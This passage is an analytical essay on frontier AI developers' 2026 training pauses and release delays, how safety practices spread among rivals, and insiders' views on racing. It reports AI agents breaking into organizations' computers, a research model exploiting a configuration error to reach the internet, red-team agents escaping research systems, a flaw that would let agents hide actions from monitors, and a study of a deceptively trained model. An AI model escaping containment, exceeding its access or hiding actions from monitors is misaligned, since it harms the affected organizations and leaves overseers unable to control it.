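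OpenAI used the time to cut risky work off from the internet and to begin monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models used tools. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also moved safety research into the new, more secure systems before other work. It wrote that these measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

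The developer whose product was breaking into strangers' computers had less choice about stopping than Anthropic had with Mythos. Any company in that position would have had to do something similar, whatever it thought about the future of AI. Such a pause shows that a developer responds to harm that has already happened, but the argument for leading requires a developer that stops before the harm occurs.

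OpenAI came closer to that with Astra. On 7 August it determined from preliminary tests that the model might be critically dangerous in skilled hands, and it paused the parts of its work on Astra that didn't meet a stricter security standard. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for a similar reason, but OpenAI interrupted work on the model itself. OpenAI still said it would eventually release Astra, and it began to do so on 3 September, less than four weeks after the finding.

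In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology writer M. G. Siegler (2026) listed less flattering explanations that cynics would give: the leading companies wanted to shut out competitors, needed to control their spending before selling shares, or had run out of computing power. The last explanation doesn't fit well with OpenAI's new monitoring, which adds about a fifth to the computing power needed for the work it covers. The first two are harder to rule out, though a company that wants to impress investors would probably not announce that it had lost control of its agents.

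The new safeguards soon failed. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped using them internally until 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that the pause lasted 11 days.

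During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet. OpenAI says that before training resumed, it repaired the weaknesses they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression program that many websites use, so the exercise also helped people outside OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

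OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to start again. Three weeks later, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, said that in a review earlier in the year they had found several more weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

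In the roughly ten weeks between the July incident and 1 October, OpenAI therefore stopped reinforcement learning on its leading models for about 25 days. The September pause probably slowed OpenAI's work more per day, because its researchers also lost their best AI assistants.

On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. This was more voluntary than either training pause, because OpenAI acted before the public had the model. OpenAI gave up the revenue from this model, but it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell and was training frontier models again within days.

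### Anthropic's summer, and Google and Meta

The day after OpenAI disclosed its first pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. It had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

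Anthropic had admitted in July that Claude had broken into three organizations, so it was comparing itself favourably with OpenAI on a point where both had recently failed. It may have sincerely believed that its safeguards were better, and it may have been right. But the experiments on self-serving bias suggest that outsiders should discount this kind of judgment.

It made a larger change to its staffing. Fortune (2026) reports that it began moving product engineers to security work in April, months before it disclosed the incidents. Axios adds that pretraining researchers also switched to safeguards and security, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Moving these researchers slows the next model in a way that a late release doesn't, and the criteria mean a team can't return just because a certain date has passed.

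Anthropic also built a system that blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Safety experts told Fortune they welcomed the new controls and pauses at both companies, but some thought more was needed.

In August, two companies near the front slowed down at about the same time without any formal agreement. Siegler compared the situation to a caution flag in motor racing, when nobody may overtake. The more likely explanation is that both companies had suffered similar incidents, since neither made its pause depend on the other's and neither stopped altogether. The slowdown is also consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which restraint gets easier as the danger grows.

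Google and Meta had such incidents too, but little is publicly known about what they held back. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. It restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg said the same month that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he also implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. A short period of restricted access is hard to tell apart from an ordinary product launch, and neither company is known to have paused training.

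### Nine costly decisions

In his November essay, Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points to act on its mission. As evidence he links to a 21 October X post in which he listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticized Anthropic's handling of a leaked AI safety bill. According to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker* (2026), Calvin also criticized the change to Anthropic's promise to pause.

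Constantin describes several of the nine:

- Anthropic held Mythos back for four months.
- It turned away companies under Chinese control.
- It made its safeguards against biological weapons so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic.
- It played a part in SB 53, California's AI safety law.

Only the first of these clearly gave up time in which Anthropic was ahead, which is the sacrifice that matters to premise 5. Refusing customers costs money but doesn't bring rivals closer. Strict safeguards are good evidence that Anthropic will accept a continuing expense. Support for a safety law is the least convincing as a sacrifice, since a law also binds competitors.

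Amodei also chose the cases himself. A fair count would include decisions that went the other way, such as dropping the promise to pause when it was close to requiring action. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's record is mixed. In his view, the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its decision forced by circumstances in ways that outsiders can't easily see. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

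### From the September essay to the November delay

On 12 September, Amodei had called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. AI was advancing much faster because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a large group of agents could work together on attacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

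He proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Evaluators can check whether a company is slowing down, but having them there doesn't make it slow down. The Straits Times points out that Anthropic released a new version of one of its most powerful models days after the essay.

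Amodei hadn't promised otherwise. He defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe, and explicitly not as a halt to training. But eleven weeks passed between the essay and Anthropic's announcement of a delay in training its next model. On 30 November, in the second part of the essay, he announced several measures:

- Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. It would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then.
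- It would try out its 14-day wait before using a model that advances the frontier to improve future ones, with safety research exempt.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.
- It was using the six weeks to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to set up computing systems that would better protect its models from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

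Although Anthropic's other research continued, this is the clearest case so far of a frontier developer choosing to delay training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei stressed the decision was proactive and that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. Anthropic did face outside pressure, since calls for new restrictions on AI were growing in Washington and METR had just reported how fast the company was moving, but nobody is known to have ordered it to wait.

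Some critics suspected self-interest. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected to the law Amodei proposed in the same essay. He argued that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams let incumbents write them and then keep competitors out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That is a reasonable worry about the law, but a delay that binds only Anthropic does not keep competitors out.

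### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its own model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week delay in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

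A six-week pause in pretraining can delay AI development by just three days because pretraining is only one part of the work. While the big run is on hold, researchers can keep using smaller models to look for better methods and keep improving existing models. They can then apply what they have learned when the run starts.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect. Lifland estimates that if developers kept to it throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait applies to each new frontier model and temporarily keeps it out of capability research. That matters because, by METR's guess, about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent speedup came from using AI in its own research.

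In Lifland's model, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians, and Lifland calls those for the longer wait highly uncertain. The latter assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company with a similar rule could weaken it by making many modest improvements, none of which seemed to advance the frontier.

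In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to improve alignment. These measures are a very small start by that standard, since three days is less than 1 percent of a year and four weeks is about 8 percent.

But a delay can help in other ways. If Anthropic's engineers spend the six weeks making its models harder to steal, the models will be more secure in January even if capabilities arrive no later. Staff who move to alignment research may also make the next model better behaved than it would have been in November. Lifland's figures leave out these benefits because he estimated only how long the measures would delay capabilities.

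Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety needs. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that they are serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have them resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

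A lead of six to twelve months over China is worth having and using if Amodei is right that a year or two would provide most of the benefit. If Lifland is right, no company's lead is nearly long enough. Using it could still help a little, but the plan to race ahead and then use the lead to make AI safe would fail even if the company kept its word.

### What the delay cost, and who was ahead

If the gap between American developers is three months, a six-week delay uses up about half of it. This can be true even if Lifland is right that the delay hardly slows Anthropic's research, and so should hardly reduce its research lead. Customers may get the next model six weeks late while Anthropic's researchers fall only a few days behind. In that case, the delay again cost Anthropic mainly sales.

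Anthropic's shares had been trading for only eleven days, and they rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. Investors didn't seem alarmed, but the rise doesn't show that they liked the delay, because one day's price has many causes and AI shares had been falling sharply. Shareholders couldn't easily have prevented the delay, because Anthropic's co-founders or a trust control the vote on key matters.

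The public evidence suggests that Anthropic was near the front when it paused, but without a clear lead. Siegler wrote in August that Google had fallen behind again, but by November it had caught up. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. That is only one test of one skill, and Anthropic may have had better models that it hadn't released.

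Anthropic's delay is more impressive in one respect because the company had a close rival when it slowed down. But having a close rival also reduces the benefit of the delay to everyone else. If Google is level with Anthropic and doesn't wait, the first dangerous system could arrive just as soon, from Google instead.

Google released Neon 12 days before Amodei announced the delay, so the release can't have been a response to it. Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process Amodei wants to slow. OpenAI responded to Amodei's announcement the same day with Altman and Brockman's essay, in which they proposed common rules but announced no new delay.

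By January, Anthropic will know more about what its rivals did during the six weeks. If they have moved ahead and Anthropic's safety work is unfinished, Amodei will have to choose between extending the delay, as he said he would, and starting the run. That decision will test premise 5 more severely than the original delay did.

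## Whether rivals copied the leader's safety practices

The measures Anthropic announced in November 2026 gain little time if Anthropic alone takes them, but they could gain much more if its rivals did the same. Safety-focused developers' main reply to critics relies on the hope that rivals will follow. They say a careful company may speed up the field but also makes the other companies more careful. This benefit is g in the entry formula.

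### How the race to the top should work

Amodei explained the idea in full that November. He wrote that the aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and use "market-like forces" to spread them to other companies, rather than to build safe AI first.

Rivals can copy some safety practices without being pressured to, because anyone can use a safety technique once a company has published it. In 2023 a Vox reporter listened to Anthropic researchers discussing a version of Claude whose secret goal was to say "paperclip" as often as possible. The researchers wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. If they published the answer, it would be as useful to OpenAI as to Anthropic.

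Other practices take money or time, so rivals need a reason to adopt them. Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

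The evidence for the recruitment story is Amodei's word, and he doesn't name a practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care about it. A rival could also respond by overstating how closely it follows the practice.

Customers mostly reward the kind of safety that protects them. A business wants a model that resists prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, calls that model's resistance world class. But a business gains little from safeguards that stop a stranger from making a biological weapon, and its own biologists may find them a nuisance. Rivals already cite Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a reason to choose their models instead, so customer pressure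 favors weaker safeguards of this kind.

Amodei has been inconsistent about how much a company needs to lead. In his November essay, he wrote that the race to the top "just doesn't work quite as powerfully" from behind. A month earlier, in a reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he had called its forces "hugely more effective" at the frontier. If the November version is right, a company could stay slightly behind the leaders, speed up the field less and keep most of its influence.

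The table summarizes four practices whose spread can be dated.

| Practice | Who was first | Who followed | How close the copy was | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scaling policy | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI after 3 months, Google DeepMind after 8, Meta after 17 | Similar in form, weaker in governance | Promises at summits |
| Long safety report with a new model | OpenAI, March 2023 | Anthropic after 4 months, Google unevenly | Varied | European and American law |
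| Interpretability research | Researchers at Google and OpenAI | Anthropic from 2021, then back to the others | Close | Useful for building products |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI pledged the same day and signed agreements after 2 months | Much narrower | White House accord, security incidents |

### Scaling policies

The spread of scaling policies is the best evidence for the race to the top. Anthropic published the first one, and by March 2026 Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks. They write that many of these companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

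Anthropic wasn't the leader in capability when it set this example. The best model in September 2023 was GPT-4, and Anthropic didn't release a better one until March 2024. METR (then called ARC Evals), which doesn't build frontier models, had also been developing the idea and published its own case for such policies in September 2023.

Governments also did much to spread the policies. Before the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI announced that it was working on a policy similar to Anthropic's. *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* presented Anthropic's policy to the governments there. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before a third summit in Paris the following February. Google DeepMind published its framework a few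 days before Seoul, and Meta published one a week before Paris.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, which fits the Paris deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists frameworks from Naver, a South Korean internet company, and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. Neither competes with Anthropic for many recruits, so a promise to governments is a likelier explanation for their frameworks than the competition for job candidates that Amodei describes. Dubach (2026) likewise points out in *Two Anthropics* that OpenAI and Google could have developed similar frameworks in parallel under the same regulatory pressure. He thinks this makes the race to the top harder to disprove than it looks.

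Anthropic does deserve some credit, though, for what companies did because governments asked, since officials could ask for a scaling policy more easily once they had seen one. Williams and Freund say these frameworks also served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Influencing laws may matter more than being copied voluntarily, because a law also covers companies that don't care what recruits think. Still, officials might have got much the same template from METR.

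The copies were also weaker in places. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each company's framework on risk governance, which includes who is responsible for decisions and who checks them. Anthropic, which set the example, scored 49 percent, OpenAI 35, Microsoft 25 and Amazon 21. One interpretation in the study is that good governance practices already exist but companies haven't adopted them.

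### Safety reports and interpretability

Google researchers proposed a short form of safety report, the "model card", in 2018. OpenAI set the example for longer reports when it published the GPT-4 System Card in March 2023, and Anthropic published a comparable document with Claude 2 that July. Anthropic can therefore copy good practices from a company that critics consider less careful.

By February 2026 even the wording of the reports had become similar. Transformer's *Going in blind* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within an hour of each other, and that both companies wrote that they could not rule out certain dangers. Anthropic's existing tests of hacking skill had all become too easy for its model. To judge whether the model could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic resorted to a survey of 16 employees. The reports were similar because both companies' models were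 getting too good for the tests, since neither company could have copied the other's report within an hour.

In 2025, Google published its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. In October 2026 it published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a 217-page safety and security report with sections on independent outside testing. Mowshowitz welcomed the length but often couldn't tell what the scores meant, and he thought Google had picked its comparisons to flatter the new model. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers now calls for safety and security reports, so Google probably had a legal reason to write one.

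Anthropic's newer practice of publishing Risk Reports had spread less when Williams and Freund wrote about it in March. In these reports, Anthropic explains why it decided to go ahead with its models, including some that only its own staff can use. Williams and Freund found no other frontier developer explaining such decisions in a structured way.

Rivals closely copied technical work in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Chris Olah led early work on it at Google and then at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. In October 2023, a few weeks after another group published a similar method, Anthropic published a way to break down a small model's internal activity into features that people can understand. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both published improvements to the method within eight months.

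However, developers have their own good reasons to want this research. In November 2026 OpenAI arranged for Goodfire, an interpretability company, to help it monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A company that considered paying that much probably doesn't need a rival's example to see the value of interpretability.

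### Embedded evaluators

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators employee-like access. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Altman replied the same day that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same". Musk and Hassabis also endorsed the essay. No other safety practice in the table got such a fast response from a rival.

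OpenAI and Anthropic were already moving toward outside assessment. METR published reviews of work by the two companies within five days of each other in October 2025. The next month, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described independent assessment as critical to AI safety. In a pilot that began in February 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

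Outside evaluators had access but were not yet independent. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another organization investigate on site for only six days in total.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees got company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question them in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those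 on the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. One of its sources said Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. Press attention may therefore have improved the leader's version as well as its rival's.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. These give the evaluators real access to unreleased models and training data, but much less than Altman had promised:

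- METR's first assessment covers a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR had proposed.
- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently.
- Transluce has six weeks, and can't tell the public what it finds out about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
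- No evaluator has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

Mowshowitz adds that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms, though the magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz is still glad the agreements exist, and hopes OpenAI will use the pilot as a step toward what Altman promised.

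OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September, which includes independent assessment of safety controls, but didn't mention Altman's pledge, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Altman made that pledge more than two weeks before the accord, so the accord can't explain it. Amodei's proposal, or the embarrassment over Hugging Face, is a better explanation. But the accord may explain why OpenAI settled for less than Altman had pledged, because it gave the company an easier promise to keep.

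### Copying in the other direction

Companies can also loosen a practice because a rival has. The clearest example is from February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause at a time when competitors were "blazing ahead", as an executive told Semafor. Anthropic had hoped that other companies would follow its example and adopt its standard, and it lowered the standard partly because they hadn't. The causal evidence is better here than in most cases of companies copying a rival's stricter practice, because Anthropic itself named its rivals' behaviour as a reason.

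In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider giving personal views writes that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Williams and Freund write that in 2023 this escape clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. They add that in the second version of the policy, from October 2024, Anthropic broadened the clause to cover any rival about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

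In February 2025, Google DeepMind made its safeguards depend partly on its rivals', and OpenAI reserved a similar right that April. The broader exception appeared at all three companies within about six months, faster than the original policies spread. This doesn't prove copying, because all three feared losing to a careless competitor, but the same doubt applies to the spread of the original policies.

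Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Two months later, OpenAI omitted its promise to step aside from its new principles, but Altman gave a different reason, and no rival seems to have publicly cited Anthropic's change. Competition may explain more of the loosening than imitation does. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026), Hassabis warns that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, and the people who told the Financial Times about OpenAI's shorter safety tests in 2025 blamed competition for them.

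### What rivals don't copy

Critics say rivals copy the safety practices that are cheap and visible. A company can write a safety framework in a few months and publish it before a summit. Protecting models from theft costs far more, and outsiders can hardly see it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of how well AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments. The companies did best on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as made by AI, and worst on preventing model theft.

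Amodei's own list of costly decisions supports the critics. He wrote in October 2026 that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was still the only frontier developer that refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. Rivals also win customers by having more permissive biological safeguards, so they haven't matched Anthropic's. These decisions show that Anthropic is sincere, but a practice that rivals reject adds nothing to g.

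Dubach proposes comparing how fast safety practices spread with how fast capabilities do. DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI's. After Anthropic published a scaling policy, OpenAI took about three months to publish its own, Google DeepMind took eight, and Meta took seventeen. Dubach concluded in May 2026 that capabilities were spreading faster. The comparison is a little unfair to safety, since a safety practice that is copied slowly can still be in place before the models that make it necessary. But DeepSeek's model worked about as well as OpenAI's, while OpenAI's version of embedded evaluation leaves out much of what made the idea attractive.

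### How large g could be

A practice adds to g only if rivals adopt it because of the leader and it then lowers their risk. Suppose a practice would remove 2 percentage points of risk if every rival followed it fully. If rivals' versions are half as effective as the original, they remove 1 point. If there was an even chance that summits or laws would have led rivals to adopt the same versions anyway, the leader is responsible for half a point of the reduction. In Gan's examples, companies respond to better safety methods by racing faster, which cancels a quarter to a third of the gain. That leaves about 0.35 points, so a company that adds 1 point of risk by speeding up the field would need about three such practices to offset it.

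These numbers are invented, and a leader whose policy became the basis of a well-enforced law could claim much more. The record suggests that g is above zero, because OpenAI would probably not have pledged employee-like access that September if Amodei hadn't proposed it. But it contains little evidence that a company must lead in capability to have this influence. Anthropic introduced its most widely copied practice while it was behind OpenAI, and METR, which had no frontier model of its own, helped develop it.

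## What people inside the companies say, and what they stand to gain

Amodei's account of how safety practices spread relies on people who choose an employer because it seems responsible. Some of these people have publicly explained their choice, and they concede much of what critics say about racing.

### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who had spent years studying how AI might cause a catastrophe, explained why he was leaving a large charitable funder to help write Claude's constitution. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and thinks Anthropic could be the company that does it. He thinks no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that medical or economic benefits don't justify the risk at present. He writes that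 the only viable excuse for trying to build it is that somebody else may do so anyway.

He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier company can study the most advanced models, publish what it learns and warn the world credibly if something looks wrong. He expects this to outweigh what Anthropic adds to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he admits that the comparison can mislead, because Anthropic's safety researchers would then be working somewhere else.

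Carlsmith mostly defends doing research near the front of the race, and he relies little on premise 5. He is wary of any story in which Anthropic helps by doing something that badly hurts its business. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if no other company does, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

He also argues that even if Anthropic did more harm than good, some people could be right to work there because their own work made things better. This is plausible for somebody who tests models for dangerous behaviour, but much less so for the engineers who make the models more capable. Even where the argument holds, it does not justify the company itself.

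### Karnofsky's tigers

Holden Karnofsky advises Anthropic on preparing for advanced AI and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he rejected the idea that developers are stuck in a race none of them wants. He said too many of them don't believe in the danger or don't mind it, and would be delighted to have a better chance of winning if Anthropic dropped out. In his view, racing against them is no more a defection in a prisoner's dilemma than fighting tigers in the wilderness would be.

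He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everybody who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies. He would welcome that, but thought losing those people would do more harm than the slowdown would do good.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that this might have been false in 2019, when there were few serious developers and their leaders were worried. Karnofsky partly agreed. He thought a mass withdrawal then would have slowed AI more, but still only moderately, and that nobody would have done much with the extra time.

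He was more open than Amodei about wanting to win, and said it was legitimate to race to build AI before others in order to do more good with it than they would. He also warned that anyone who trusted an AI company because of an "ironclad" safety policy would be disappointed. His job at the time included working out how to revise Anthropic's policy, and seven months later the company dropped its promise to pause.

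Karnofsky predicted that almost nothing would change if everyone in the industry suddenly said what they really thought about slowing down. He said he would have "egg on my face" if they all turned out to secretly want to slow down, and that he would be amazed if that were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China.

### The open letter

A year later, in "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers jointly asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 five days later, and the number eventually reached 1,386.

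The letter's signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. That seems to count against Karnofsky's prediction, although some signers may have changed their minds after the Hugging Face break-in that month. His predictions about the people he named have held up better. Zuckerberg saw no need for a joint slowdown, and Musk, despite endorsing Amodei's essay, is not publicly known to have slowed his own company. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing from the letter.

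The letter says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios read it slightly more strongly, as saying that no developer can risk doing so. Anthropic's six-week delay in November suggests that a company can resist that pressure for a while. The letter also supports the charge that the argument for leading is self-defeating, because its signers include employees of rival companies, which put this pressure on one another.

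The letter is a poor measure of what staff believe. Mowshowitz reprints a rough count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's employees may be more worried, or the organizers may have known more of them. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, been busy or never seen it.

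Signing was also fairly safe for most people, because their employers approved. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Nate Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling" and that its phrases about security and oversight made the problem sound manageable. Mowshowitz thinks this vagueness was right because it attracted more signatures, but it also makes the signatures weaker evidence of what people believe. For example, Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while his colleague Micah Carroll signed and suggested that the world might soon want an indefinite ban.

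A good survey would put the same questions to a random sample of staff at every developer. It could ask which other company they think is the most careful, and whether they would advise a friend who worries about AI to work there. No survey seems to have asked staff to compare their employers in this way. In November 2026 Axios reported, from more than two dozen sources, that some staff doubted whether their companies could release their best models safely. That report is more specific than the letter, but so few people can't show how common the doubt is.

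### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon and Carlsmith both signed the letter as Anthropic employees. Six weeks later Coxon resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

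He gave different explanations for the two companies. According to a translation of his post in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he thought many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped the danger. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. This is the argument for leading in order to be safe, as a departing employee heard it from his colleagues. He considered it an arrogant gamble for a private company to take, and thought a company should be extraordinarily confident that no better course existed before choosing it.

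He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, but he feared that racing would eventually force it to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing on. If he is right, Anthropic's staff may be overestimating their rivals, as the American missile analysts did. But he had been there for only four months, and someone about to quit over racing may be quick to see paranoia in colleagues who stay.

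The next day Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

Coxon, Hubinger and Carlsmith agree that the danger is severe, but they disagree about what else could be done. Coxon was optimistic that American developers could agree to set a common pace, and thought avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Carlsmith also wants a coordinated halt until people know how to build superintelligence safely. But he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down alone while some of its competitors say they would continue regardless of what others did.

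Their jobs may explain part of the disagreement. Coxon's work made models more capable, while Hubinger tests whether they can be trusted. Carlsmith's argument about individual jobs implies that Coxon could have been right to leave and Hubinger right to stay, even at the same company.

### Salaries, shares and pledges

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. Much of an employee's pay comes as shares, and some people hold far more than others. Wiblin told Karnofsky in 2025 that Karnofsky's family's stake was worth tens of millions of dollars, and conceivably hundreds of millions. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, employees can check daily how the company's decisions may have affected their savings.

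Karnofsky called the worry about his judgment "totally legitimate". He said he had never cared much about money, but he didn't expect listeners to believe him. He added that they shouldn't trust him in general. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and perhaps a family. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave, and said he might give up the shares later.

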